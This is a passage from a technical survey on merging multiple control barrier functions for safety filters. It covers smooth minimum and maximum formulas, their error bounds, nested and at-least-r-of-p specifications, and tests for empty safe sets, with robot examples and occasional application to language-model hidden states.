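The robot starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$, its nominal input is $(-1, -1)$, and $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the filter enforces only the constraint with the lowest value at each moment. While the left wall is nearer, the filter slows the leftward motion but does not change the downward motion, so the floor soon becomes nearer. The filter then slows the downward motion instead, until the wall is nearer again. The robot zigzags down the diagonal, and both distances shrink at an average rate of $(1 + s)/2$, where $s$ is their common value. It passes through the corner after about 0.8 seconds and comes to rest near $(-1, -1)$, one unit beyond both surfaces. If the filter enforces both conditions at once, the input on the diagonal is $(-s, -s)$ and the robot never reaches the corner.

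*Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (Kamaldar, 2026) makes the same point with a robot exactly at such a corner. If the filter enforces only the wall constraint, it accepts the input $(0, -1)$, which takes the robot through the floor.

The remedy is to enforce every constraint whose value is within a small distance $\delta$ of the minimum. Glotfelter and colleagues call these the almost-active constraints. The distance must be positive so that a barrier tied for the minimum at one state is also enforced at all nearby states. Its condition then holds for every velocity the controller can switch between there. Their proof allows discontinuous inputs as long as they are bounded. They tested the method on five real wheeled robots, two leaders and three followers. The inputs were discontinuous, as expected, but the combined barrier stayed positive throughout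 and both leaders reached their goals.

Kamaldar's proof assumes a Lipschitz continuous controller, which is hard to justify because the input can jump when a new constraint is added. In his simulation of a robot in a unit square with $\delta = 0.05$, the lowest barrier value was about $-10^{-17}$, which is rounding error.

His main contribution is an efficient way to compute the derivatives. It evaluates the barrier with dual numbers, which pair a value with its rate of change, and takes at most four times the usual number of operations. Each pass covers only one direction of motion, and the filter needs one pass for the drift and one for each component of the input. The method therefore suits a robot with two inputs, which needs three passes, but a hidden state with 4,096 components would need 4,097. The operation count also excludes solving the QP afterwards.

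In a group of rules joined by OR, Kamaldar enforces only the constraint with the largest value, since satisfying one rule is enough. The control input can still jump when a different constraint becomes the largest, for example when a robot switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing above it.

Kinks in the minimum and maximum matter less in discrete time. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) points out that they need no nonsmooth theory there, because the condition compares barrier values at successive steps and contains no gradient. A discrete-time condition would suit a language model, but if the barrier is a neural network, its value at the next state is not linear in the input, so the filter is no longer a QP. *BarrierSteer* keeps the gradient condition, so the kinks still matter there.

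### The smooth minimum and its error

The smooth minimum from the previous section removes the kinks:

$$B = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa b_k}, \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

Let $m$ be the smallest of the $b_k$. The sum contains the term $e^{-\kappa m}$, and none of its $K$ terms is larger, so

$$e^{-\kappa m} \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa b_k} \le K e^{-\kappa m}.$$

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-1/\kappa$, which reverses the inequalities, gives

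$$\min_k b_k - \frac{\ln K}{\kappa} \le B \le \min_k b_k.$$

The upper bound provides safety, because if $B \ge 0$, every $b_k$ is at least zero and the merged set lies inside the joint safe set. The lower bound limits how conservative the merged constraint can be. The gap between $B$ and the smallest $b_k$ reaches $\ln K/\kappa$ only where all $K$ barriers are equal, and it is close to zero where one barrier is far below the others.

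Several recent robot controllers use this formula. *A Closed-Form CLF-CBF Controller for Whole-Body Continuum Soft Robot Collision Avoidance* (2026) merges the distances between a soft robot and all its obstacles so that the controller needs no numerical solver. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) uses the formula for the same reason.

The gap between $B$ and the true minimum depends on the number of barriers, even when some are redundant. If the designer adds an exact copy of every barrier, the joint safe set stays the same but $B$ falls by $\ln 2/\kappa$ everywhere. Fourteen classifiers that largely agree therefore put $B$ almost the full $\ln 14/\kappa$ below the true minimum. Dividing the sum by $K$ would cancel this reduction, but it would also raise $B$ above the true minimum at most states, and $B \ge 0$ would no longer imply that every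 rule holds.

The gap also has to be small compared with the barrier values. With fourteen barriers limited to values between −1 and 1 and $\kappa = 10$, the gap can reach 0.26. With $\kappa = 2$, it can reach 1.32, so $B$ is negative even where every barrier equals 1, and the merged set is empty (discussed in the next section).

*Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) builds the squeezing into the formula:

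$$B = -\frac{\gamma}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(-\kappa \tanh\frac{b_k}{\gamma}\right).$$

Multiplying by $\gamma$ restores the original units near the boundary, where $\gamma \tanh(b_k/\gamma)$ is close to $b_k$. The largest gap is then $\gamma \ln K/\kappa$.

Another way to get a smooth function is to multiply the barriers, which *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) lists alongside the smooth minimum. A product of two barriers is positive where both are positive, but also where both are negative. For example, $b_1 b_3$ is positive at states beyond both the left wall and the floor of the corridor, where the smooth minimum is correctly negative. The product therefore works only while the state is known to be inside the safe set.

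### How the smooth minimum weights the constraints

Differentiating $B$ with the chain rule gives

$$\nabla B = \frac{\sum_k e^{-\kappa b_k} \nabla b_k}{\sum_j e^{-\kappa b_j}}.$$

By the definition of $B$, the denominator equals $e^{-\kappa B}$, so

$$\nabla B = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \nabla b_k, \qquad w_k = e^{-\kappa (b_k - B)}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to one, which makes this the weighted average mentioned in the previous section. The same weights apply to the Lie derivatives, and the merged CBF condition becomes

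$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k b_k' \ge -\alpha B.$$

The ratio of two weights is $w_i/w_j = e^{-\kappa (b_i - b_j)}$. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, all weights approach $1/K$, and a constraint far from being violated influences the input as much as one about to be violated. As $\kappa$ grows, nearly all the weight moves to the lowest barrier, and $B$ behaves like the hard minimum.

For example, put the robot at $(0.5, 1.5)$ in the corridor, so that the barrier values are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5.

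| | $\kappa = 2$ | $\kappa = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left wall, $e^{-\kappa b_1}$ | 0.3679 | $4.54 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Right wall, $e^{-\kappa b_2}$ | 0.3012 | $6.14 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Floor, $e^{-\kappa b_3}$ | 0.0498 | $9.4 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Merged barrier $B$ | 0.165 | 0.494 |
| Weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | 0.512, 0.419, 0.069 | 0.881, 0.119, 0.000 |
| Gradient of $B$ | (0.093, 0.069) | (0.762, 0.000) |

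The true minimum is 0.5. $B$ is close to this value with $\kappa = 20$, but only a third of it with $\kappa = 2$. The walls' gradients point in opposite directions, so with $\kappa = 2$ they nearly cancel, leaving a gradient with a magnitude of about 0.12.

This changes what the filter allows. Suppose the nominal input is $(-1, 0)$, straight towards the left wall, and $\alpha = 1$. With $\kappa = 2$, $B$ would fall at 0.093 per second, less than the permitted 0.165, so the filter allows the full speed. With $\kappa = 20$, it reduces the speed to 0.65. A QP with a separate condition for each wall reduces it to 0.5.

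The merged filter is looser here because the right wall's rising barrier value offsets the left wall's falling one. It becomes stricter nearer the left wall. Far above the floor, the merged set for $\kappa = 2$ ends 0.068 before the left wall, so the robot cannot enter that strip even though the strip is safe. The merged set is empty when $\kappa$ is below about 1.26.

A large $\kappa$ has its own cost, which shows up in the second derivative:

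$$\nabla^2 B = \sum_k w_k \nabla^2 b_k - \kappa \sum_k w_k (\nabla b_k - \nabla B)(\nabla b_k - \nabla B)^\top.$$

The last term is $\kappa$ times a measure of how much the individual gradients disagree. With $\kappa = 20$, the horizontal component of the corridor gradient goes from 0.76 to −0.76 as the robot moves from $x_1 = 0.5$ to $x_1 = 0.6$. A controller that takes a step of 0.1 can therefore act on a gradient that has reversed by the time the step ends.

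*Control Barrier Corridors* illustrates both errors with a circular robot among obstacle points. A setting of 2 gave the wrong result for whether the robot's position was safe. A setting of 10 kept the robot safe but gave an inaccurate distance to the nearest obstacle. A setting of 100 gave an accurate distance but a less smooth gradient. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), which merges learned neural barriers, describes the same trade-off.

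To keep the gap within a tolerance $g$, the designer needs $\kappa \ge \ln K/g$, which is about 53 for $K = 14$ barriers and $g = 0.05$. The weights can change substantially when the barrier values shift relative to one another by $1/\kappa$, or about 0.02 in this example. The shift in a single control step should therefore be well below that. If the step cannot be made short enough, the designer has to accept a wider gap or keep the constraints separate. A later section covers controllers that adjust the merging weights during operation.

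Computing the exponentials directly fails for large $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 100$ and a barrier value of −8, the formula contains $e^{800}$, too large for standard double-precision arithmetic. The equivalent form

$$B = m - \frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_k e^{-\kappa (b_k - m)}$$

avoids this, because its largest exponential is always 1.

Molnar and Ames acknowledge that choosing $\kappa$ well does not by itself make $B$ a CBF. *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Alan and De Schutter, 2025) gives conditions under which $B$ is a CBF when $\kappa$ is large enough.

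### The smooth maximum and its buffer

For rules joined by OR, the corresponding formula is

$$B = \frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\kappa b_k}, \qquad \max_k b_k \le B \le \max_k b_k + \frac{\ln K}{\kappa}.$$

The bounds follow as before, but now the error is on the dangerous side. $B$ can be positive where every $b_k$ is negative, so the merged set can contain states that break all the rules. Molnar and Ames correct this by subtracting a buffer $c$:

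$$B = \frac{1}{\kappa} \left( \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\kappa b_k} - c \right).$$

With $c = \ln K$, $B$ never exceeds the true maximum, so the merged set lies inside the allowed set. A smaller $c$ may be enough if only a few barriers can be near the maximum at the same time.

Molnar and Ames use the example of a rectangular robot that has to get past a rectangular obstacle. The centre of the robot must stay outside a larger rectangle that combines the sizes of both. A point is outside if it is to the left, to the right, above or below, so the rule joins four half-planes with OR, each with the signed distance to its edge as the barrier. They use $\kappa = 2$, compare buffers of 0, $\ln 2$ and $\ln 4$, and choose $\ln 2$ because two edges meet at each corner.

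Suppose the combined rectangle is 2 units wide and 2 units high. The table gives the distance between the rectangle and the edge of the merged set, which is negative where the merged set reaches into the rectangle. At the corners, the distance is measured along each axis.

| Buffer | At the middle of a side | At a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| $\ln 2$ | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| $\ln 4$ | 0.66 | 0.34 |

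Without a buffer, the robot could cut deep into the corners. The general buffer $\ln 4$ is safe everywhere but keeps the robot 0.66 away from the sides. The buffer $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ fits much better but is very slightly too small. The sum is a convex function of position, so its maximum over the rectangle is at the corners. There, the two nearby edges contribute $1 + 1$ and the two far edges add 0.037, so the exact buffer is $\ln 2.037 \approx 0.711$.

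In Molnar and Ames's simulation with $\ln 2$, the robot went around the obstacle and reached its goal with a continuous input. When they let $\kappa$ grow without limit, the corner became sharp and the vertical velocity jumped.

Using the smaller buffer requires knowing how many barriers can be near their joint maximum at the same state. Nobody knows this for a group of neural networks, so the safe choice for learned barriers is $\ln K$.

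### Nested combinations

For specifications that mix AND and OR, Molnar and Ames apply both formulas level by level. They first convert each barrier $b_k$ to $H_k = e^{\kappa b_k}$, then replace the members of each OR with $\sum_j H_j$ and the members of each AND with $1/\sum_j (1/H_j)$. They take the logarithm only once, at the top level, where $B = (\ln H - c)/\kappa$.

The errors from the levels add up. Suppose that the specification has one level of ORs with at most $K_{\text{or}}$ members each and one level of ANDs with at most $K_{\text{and}}$. Then $B$ differs from the exact minimum–maximum expression $B_{\text{exact}}$ by

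$$-\frac{\ln K_{\text{and}} + c}{\kappa} \le B - B_{\text{exact}} \le \frac{\ln K_{\text{or}} - c}{\kappa}.$$

One of their simulations has three rectangular obstacles. The robot must be outside all three (an AND), and being outside each one means being in at least one of four half-planes (an OR), which makes twelve barriers. With $\kappa = 10$ and $c = \ln 2$, the error lies between −0.18 and +0.07. Because this range includes positive values, the general bound does not prove the merged set safe, and the safety argument again relies on only two edges meeting at a corner. With $c = \ln 4$, the error lies between −0.25 and 0, so the bound alone proves the merged set safe.

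In another simulation, a robot had to stay between the two edges of road 1 OR road 2 OR road 3 OR road 4. It also returned to the road when it started outside the edges. Molnar and Ames contrast this recovery with the 2016 method for robot teams, which worked only for states already inside the safe set.

### At least r of p

Some specifications ask for a number of satisfied rules and do not care which. Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, handle "at least $r$ of $p$ rules" by sorting. At least $r$ rules hold exactly when the $r$-th largest barrier value is non-negative, so $B$ is that value. AND is the case $r = p$ and OR is the case $r = 1$. The filter then enforces one inequality per barrier:

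$$b_k' \ge -\alpha \left( B + |b_k - B| \right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, p.$$

For a barrier at or above $B$, the right-hand side is the ordinary $-\alpha b_k$. The further a barrier is below $B$, the faster it may fall. Suppose that two of three rules must hold and the barrier values are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3. Then $B = 0.4$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the three barriers may fall at up to 0.9, 0.4 and 1.1 per second. The third rule is already broken, and the filter lets the system break it further. If the third barrier rises towards 0.4, its limit shrinks towards 0.4 per second, so two barriers have the same limit when they swap places in the ranking. This keeps the conditions continuous without smoothing.

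Nested specifications change the formula for $B$ but add no inequalities. In Ong and colleagues' simulation, eleven robots patrol two L-shaped regions, and at least four must be in each region at all times. Each region takes six half-planes to describe, so the QP has $11 \times 12 = 132$ inequalities. Listing every permitted combination would produce 5,448.

This rule can combine several learned classifiers of the *same* hazard. Suppose three classifiers each miss 5% of unsafe states and wrongly reject 5% of safe ones, with independent errors. If all three must accept a state (AND), they miss 0.01% of unsafe states and wrongly reject 14.3% of safe ones. If one acceptance is enough (OR), the two rates are swapped. If two of three must accept, both rates are about 0.7%. Classifiers trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

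The filter's weak point is that a single input may not be able to satisfy all its constraints. It constrains every barrier, including those of rules that are currently broken, and Ong and colleagues do not establish when one input can satisfy all the inequalities. They consider this less of a problem for teams of robots, where each robot has its own input. But in a language model, the same input must satisfy every barrier on the hidden state.

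### Keeping every constraint separate

If all the rules must hold, the designer can skip merging and give the QP one inequality per barrier. Isaly, Ghanbarpour and colleagues (2024) develop the theory for this case in *On the Feasibility and Continuity of Feedback Controllers*. Controllers that satisfy every condition keep the state in the exact joint safe set, with no smoothing error and no parameter $\kappa$.

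They also show that the input from a QP is continuous if the conditions vary continuously with the state and, at every state, some input strictly satisfies all of them. Continuity is weaker than the Lipschitz continuity that many safety theorems assume, but it is enough for their main invariance theorem.

Separate conditions also protect the constraints that still hold when another is violated. Isaly and colleagues prove that, if the conditions are feasible and enforced everywhere, the safe set of any subgroup of the constraints is forward invariant too. If noise pushes the robot below the floor of the corridor, the QP brings it back up and still keeps it off the walls. With a smooth minimum, $B$ is negative and nearly all the weight is on the floor constraint. The merged condition requires only that $B$ recover, so the robot may cross a wall on the way. This is a strong argument for separate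 constraints in language models, whose hidden states may well start outside some of the safe sets.

However, the QP usually needs a numerical solver and has no solution if the conditions conflict. A merged condition always has a solution where $L_g B$ is nonzero and the input is unlimited. Every barrier must still be evaluated, since $B$ depends on all of them, but merging can save gradient computations when the networks share layers, because a single backward pass gives the gradient of $B$. The worked case on language models includes measured times.

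In the table below, $K$ is the number of barriers. None of the rules guarantees that the combined safe set contains any states or that the learned barriers are correct.

| Rule | What the filter enforces | Smoothness | Computing cost per step | Tuning (besides $\alpha$) | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard minimum and maximum | The exact specification, through all near-active constraints | Kinks at ties; inputs can jump | All barrier values, gradients of the near-active ones, a small QP | $\delta$ | A common input for the near-active constraints; a continuous input |
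| Smooth minimum (AND) | A set inside the joint safe set | Smooth, but gradients turn quickly for large $\kappa$ | All barriers, then an explicit formula | $\kappa$ | That $B$ is a CBF; protection of the other rules once one is broken |
| Smooth maximum (OR) | A set inside the allowed one if the buffer is large enough | As for the smooth minimum | As for the smooth minimum | $\kappa$ and buffer | Safety with too small a buffer; that $B$ is a CBF |
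| Nested smooth formula | An approximation of any mix of AND and OR | As for the smooth minimum | As for the smooth minimum | $\kappa$ and buffer | Safety with too small a buffer; that $B$ is a CBF |
| At least $r$ of $p$ | The exact specification, including nested ones | Continuous input if strictly feasible | Sorting and a QP with one inequality per barrier | None | A common input, especially where some rules are broken |
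| Separate constraints (AND) | The exact joint safe set | Continuous input if strictly feasible | A QP with $K$ inequalities | None | A common input for all $K$ conditions |

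## Checking that the merged set contains any states

For rules joined by AND, the designer has to check that both the joint safe set and the merged set contain states before running the controller. The joint safe set can be empty because the rules contradict each other. The merged set can be empty even when the joint safe set is not, because the smooth minimum lies below the true minimum.

### The largest value of the smallest barrier

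A state belongs to the joint safe set if and only if its smallest barrier value is at least zero. So the joint safe set contains a state if and only if

$$m^* = \max_{x \in X}\ \min_k b_k(x) \ \ge\ 0,$$

where $X$ is the set of states in which the system can realistically be. (A maximum exists if the barriers are continuous and $X$ is closed and bounded.) If $m^*$ is positive, it is the margin available for smoothing and for errors in the barriers. If it is negative, the barriers tied for the lowest value at the best state are the ones in conflict there. With learned barriers that may be wrong by up to $e$, the correct barriers certainly share a state if $m^* \ge e$ and certainly share none if $m^* < -e$.

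For a robot, $X$ can be the floor of the room. For a language model, it should be the hidden states that the model produces on real prompts, since a vector that satisfies fourteen classifiers is useless if no text produces it. The version of the test that needs the least computation evaluates every barrier on recorded states and looks for a state where no barrier is negative. Tran and colleagues make such states likely by training the barriers jointly, with a loss that penalises every safe training state at which any barrier is negative. Barriers trained separately on different data share no such term.

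### Flat constraints

The Safety Polytope in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* consists of inequalities $\varphi_k^\top z \le \xi_k$ in which both $\varphi_k$ and $\xi_k$ are learned, and their form does not guarantee that any $z$ satisfies them all. For flat constraints like these, a linear program settles the question by looking for the largest ball that fits inside the polytope. A ball with centre $z$ and radius $r$ reaches furthest towards boundary $k$ at the point $z + r\varphi_k/\|\varphi_k\|$. Putting that point into the inequality gives the program

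$$\max_{z,\,r}\ r \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi_k^\top z + r\,\|\varphi_k\| \le \xi_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

The objective and constraints are linear in $z$ and $r$, so a solver finds the global optimum. If the optimal $r$ is negative, the polytope is empty. This is the max-min test with each barrier divided by the length of its gradient, so $r$ is a distance.

For the three constraints $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \ge 0$ and $z_1 + z_2 \le c$, the best centre has $z_1 = z_2 = r$, and the third constraint gives $r = c/(2 + \sqrt{2})$. The radius is about 0.29 for $c = 1$ and about $-0.29$ for $c = -1$. The negative radius means the set is empty. Adding the three inequalities also proves this, because $z$ cancels and leaves $0 \le -1$. Any empty polytope can be proved empty this way, with suitable non-negative weights on the inequalities.

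In a space with many dimensions, the linear program may have a solution that is far from anything the network computes. If the $K$ vectors $\varphi_k$ are linearly independent, some $z$ satisfies all the inequalities whatever the thresholds, and the ball can grow without limit. The designer should therefore use recorded data to bound each component of $z$. The problem remains a linear program with these bounds.

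### Neural barriers

With neural barriers, the smallest value can have many local maxima, and no general method finds the highest one quickly. A practical approach is to run gradient searches from many recorded states. Each search climbs the smooth minimum, first with a small $\kappa$ so that every barrier has some influence, then with a larger $\kappa$, while staying within a fixed distance of recorded states. It then evaluates the true minimum at the state it reaches.

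If one run ends at a state in $X$ where no barrier is negative, the joint safe set is non-empty, and evaluating the $K$ networks once at that state confirms it. If every run fails, the result is inconclusive, since each run may have stopped at a local maximum. Random sampling can also miss a small joint safe set. If 10,000 independent samples contain no acceptable state, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of states drawn from the sampling distribution are acceptable, but some may still exist.

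Proving that the joint safe set is empty requires an argument about all of $X$. The slope bound used earlier to extend a barrier's sign from samples to whole regions also works here. If each barrier changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every state in $X$ is within $\epsilon$ of a sample, and the smallest barrier value is below $-L\epsilon$ at every sample, then the joint safe set is empty. The number of samples needed again grows exponentially with the dimension.

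The other option is a formal solver. In *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025) check barrier conditions with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either proves that no state in a region satisfies a formula or returns a candidate state. They assume that the origin is safe, so they don't need the emptiness test, but the same kind of solver could be applied to the formula "every $b_k(x) \ge 0$". Solvers of the type they use work to a numerical tolerance, so a returned state still needs checking against the barriers. The paper's first two examples have only two state variables, and nothing there suggests that the method would scale to hidden states.

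### How smoothing empties a set

Now suppose $m^*$ is positive. The merged set consists of the states where the smooth minimum $B$ is at least zero. Two conditions follow from the formula for $B$ alone.

First, the lower bound from the previous section, $B \ge \min_k b_k - \ln K/\kappa$, gives a sufficient condition. The merged set is non-empty if at some state

$$\min_k b_k(x) \ge \frac{\ln K}{\kappa}.$$

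The second condition is necessary. By the definition of $B$, a state is in the merged set if and only if $\sum_k e^{-\kappa b_k(x)} \le 1$. Write $\bar b(x)$ for the plain average of the $K$ barrier values. The exponential function is convex, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa b_k(x)} \ \ge\ e^{-\kappa \bar b(x)}.$$

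If the sum on the left is at most 1, then $K e^{-\kappa \bar b(x)} \le 1$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\bar b(x) \ge \frac{\ln K}{\kappa}.$$

If the average of the $K$ barrier values stays below $\ln K/\kappa$ everywhere in $X$, the merged set is empty. This test can rule out a setting with a one-line calculation. Tran and colleagues merge fourteen barriers with $\kappa = 0.01$, so the average would have to reach about 264 somewhere in $X$ for the merged set to contain any states. The worked case on language models applies the test to their settings.

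The condition also gives a lower bound on $\kappa$ when the barriers are bounded above. In the tanh-scaled formula from *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, every scaled barrier value is below $\gamma$, but their average must be at least $\gamma \ln K/\kappa$ for the merged set to contain any states, so $\kappa$ must exceed $\ln K$. With fourteen barriers, the merged set is empty for any $\kappa$ below 2.64, however much free space the robot has.

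When a state meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, whether it is in the merged set depends on how its barrier values are spread. With two barriers and $\kappa = 1$, the threshold in both conditions is 0.693. Barrier values of 0.5 and 1.5 fail the sufficient condition, but the state is in the merged set because the exponentials sum to 0.83, which is below the limit of 1. Values of 0.2 and 1.3 average 0.75, which passes the necessary condition, but the state is outside the set because the exponentials sum to 1.09.

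An identity used by Wei, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors*, accounts for the difference. They state it for the smooth maximum, and with the signs changed it reads

$$B = \sum_{k} w_k b_k - \frac{S}{\kappa}, \qquad S = -\sum_k w_k \ln w_k,$$

where $w_k$ are the weights from the previous section and $S$ is their entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. $S$ is close to zero when one barrier dominates and equals $\ln K$ when all the barriers are equal. Wei and colleagues use the identity to shrink an OR combination less. They subtract $S/\kappa$ from the uncorrected smooth maximum instead of the fixed buffer $\ln K/\kappa$, and what remains is a weighted average, which can never exceed the true maximum. The same trick is unsafe for AND. Adding $S/\kappa$ back to the smooth minimum also leaves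 a weighted average, but a weighted average can be positive while one of the barriers is negative.

The derivative of $B$ with respect to $\kappa$ is $S/\kappa^2$, which is never negative. Raising $\kappa$ therefore never removes states from the merged set, so a set that is non-empty at one $\kappa$ stays non-empty at every larger one. The one case that no $\kappa$ can fix is when $m^*$ is exactly zero. The joint safe set then contains a state, but the merged set is empty because, as *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) notes, the smooth minimum is strictly less than the true minimum when there is more than one constraint.

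### A corridor between two walls

Consider one position $x$ between a left wall at 0 and a right wall at $w$:

$$b_1 = x, \qquad b_2 = w - x.$$

The joint safe set is the interval from 0 to $w$. The average of the two barriers is $w/2$ at every position, so the necessary condition is $w/2 \ge \ln 2/\kappa$. At the midline both barriers equal $w/2$, so the sufficient condition is the same inequality. The merged set is non-empty if and only if

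$$w \ge \frac{2 \ln 2}{\kappa}.$$

To find its edges, set $e^{-\kappa x} + e^{-\kappa(w - x)} = 1$, which is a quadratic equation in $e^{-\kappa x}$. The left edge is at

$$x = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4e^{-\kappa w}}}{2},$$

and the right edge is its mirror image. For $w = 1$ the smallest usable $\kappa$ is about 1.39.

| $\kappa$ | $B$ at the midline | Merged set for $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
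| 1 | −0.193 | empty |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.088 to 0.912 |
| 5 | 0.361 | 0.001 to 0.999 |

The merged set changes abruptly with $\kappa$, losing almost none of the corridor at $\kappa = 5$ and all of it at $\kappa = 1$. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* illustrates a small loss with a line between two obstacles, where the merged safe interval is slightly shorter than the exact one.

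Duplicate barriers lower $B$, which can also leave the merged set with no states in the corridor. Adding a copy of each wall's barrier lowers the midline value at $\kappa = 2$ from 0.153 to −0.193.

The merged set can also be useless without being empty. Suppose two rooms, each 2 units wide, are joined by a passage 0.6 units wide, and the barriers are the distances to the left and right walls. At $\kappa = 2$, a corridor must be at least 0.69 units wide for the merged set to include any of it, so the set still has states in both rooms but none in the passage. A search for one acceptable state would succeed in either room without revealing that the set no longer connects them.

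Wei and colleagues check that the merged set is not empty each time their robot plans ahead. They build obstacle-free polygons (polyhedra in three dimensions) around points along the planned path and merge the sides of each with a smooth minimum. Each polygon contains its own point by construction, but the smoothed region may not. They therefore test whether neighbouring smoothed regions still overlap, and whether the final corridor is connected and contains the robot and the path with a margin. If the corridor fails its test, the program halves the spacing between the points and rebuilds the regions. If repeated refinement does not help, it drops the furthest region and shortens the path. If nothing passes, it returns no corridor, which is better than returning a barrier function that is negative everywhere.

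### Signs of an empty set at run time

A designer who skips the test may still notice while the controller runs that the merged set is empty, but the signs depend on how the filter combines the constraints. The numbers here are calculated from the formulas for a robot with $x' = u$, $\alpha = 1$ and no limit on $u$.

Contradictory walls make $w$ negative. When the constraints are kept separate, the left wall requires $u \ge -x$ and the right wall requires $u \le w - x$, so both can hold only if $w \ge 0$. With $w = -0.2$, the QP has no solution at any position, and the solver reports this at the first step.

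In more dimensions the report can come late. Suppose that one rule keeps the robot inside a disc and another keeps it inside a second disc that does not touch the first. Far away from both, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, and the QP can satisfy both conditions by moving the robot towards the discs. It must fail at the state where the smallest barrier value is highest. There all the lowest barriers are negative, so each has to rise, but no direction raises them all, or the state would not be the best one. (An infeasible QP does not by itself prove that the joint safe set is empty.)

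A merged barrier gives no warning when the safe set is empty. With $w = -0.2$, $\kappa = 20$ and the robot at $x = 0$, the filter requires $u \le -0.21$. This looks like an ordinary correction, but it steers the robot towards the midline of a corridor that contains no safe states.

The filter behaves worse when the corridor exists but the merged set is empty. The table shows this case for $w = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$. Both original constraints hold at every listed position, and the last column gives the inputs that a QP with separate constraints would allow.

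| $x$ | $B$ | Slope of $B$ | Merged condition | Separate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.271 | 0.380 | $u \ge 0.71$ | −0.10 to 0.90 |
| 0.30 | −0.213 | 0.197 | $u \ge 1.08$ | −0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.45 | −0.194 | 0.050 | $u \ge 3.9$ | −0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.49 | −0.193 | 0.010 | $u \ge 19.3$ | −0.49 to 0.51 |

The separate constraints would let the robot stand still at all four positions. The merged condition requires a larger input the closer the robot comes to the midline, because $B$ must keep rising but is almost flat there. From 0.30 on, the required input violates the right wall's own condition. In continuous time, a robot starting at 0.45 would speed up without limit and reach the midline after about 0.006 seconds, where no motion could satisfy the merged condition. With a control step of 0.1 seconds, a robot at 0.49 that applies the required input lands at about 2.4, well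 beyond the right wall.

At the midline the slope is zero and the condition becomes $0 \ge 0.193$, which no input satisfies. The explicit formula of Molnar and Ames returns the nominal input unchanged wherever $L_g B$ is zero. This is correct for a genuine CBF, because the condition already holds at such states. Here the condition fails, so the formula disables the filter without an error message.

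If the merged set is empty, the clearest sign in a log is that $B$ never becomes positive while the smallest $b_k$ often does. Another sign is very large corrections that change direction from one step to the next. Recording $\min_k b_k$ next to $B$ takes almost no extra computation, since the filter already computes every barrier value.

### Choosing the smoothing parameter

The margin that matters is the one at the states the system has to be able to use, such as the start, the goal and the narrowest passage between them. Let $m$ be the lowest value of $\min_k b_k$ over those states, and $e$ the error margin for the learned barriers (zero if there is none). Then choose

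$$\kappa > \frac{\ln K}{m - e}.$$

At each of those states, $B$ is at least $m - \ln K/\kappa$, which is greater than $e$. If $m \le e$, no value of $\kappa$ is guaranteed to work, and the designer has to change the constraints or improve the barriers. The inequality should be strict. For example, in the corridor with $w = 1$ and $\kappa = 2 \ln 2$, the merged set is the single point $x = 0.5$, where the gradient is zero and the safety theorems do not apply.

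Alan and De Schutter apply the tolerance rule from the previous section to the merged set. For any $\kappa \ge \ln K/\varepsilon$, the set's boundary lies where the true minimum is between 0 and $\varepsilon$. With fourteen barriers, $m = 0.4$ and $e = 0$, the rule gives $\kappa > 6.6$. To lose only states whose smallest barrier value is below 0.1, the designer needs a $\kappa$ of at least 26.4.

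The rule assumes that all the barriers could be equally low at once. If two of the fourteen are at 0.4 and the other twelve are at 2, a $\kappa$ of about 2.2 is enough to put that state in the merged set. A designer who cannot use a large $\kappa$ can therefore compute $B$ directly at the required states. Because $B$ only rises with $\kappa$, the designer can find the smallest sufficient value by bisection.

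The controller's step length still sets the upper limit on $\kappa$. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) attributes the drawback of a large parameter to large gradients where the true minimum has a kink, but the merged constraint's gradient is a weighted average of the individual gradients, so it is never longer than the longest of them. If the smallest $\kappa$ that keeps the required states in the merged set is above the limit, the designer should enforce the constraints separately.

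## Checking that one input can satisfy every constraint

Enforcing the constraints separately avoids the smoothing error, but it works only where the constraints are compatible, meaning that one input satisfies all $K$ barrier conditions. Having a CBF for each rule does not ensure this, because the conditions may require different inputs.

For this reason, Isaly and colleagues treat the $K$ barriers as one function with $K$ components. They call it a CBF only if, at every state near the boundary of the joint safe set, some allowed input satisfies all the conditions. Such barriers have the control-sharing property, a term associated with a 2018 paper by Xu that Molnar and Ames cite.

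### The test at a single state

Define

$$r_k(x) = L_f b_k(x) + \alpha\, b_k(x).$$

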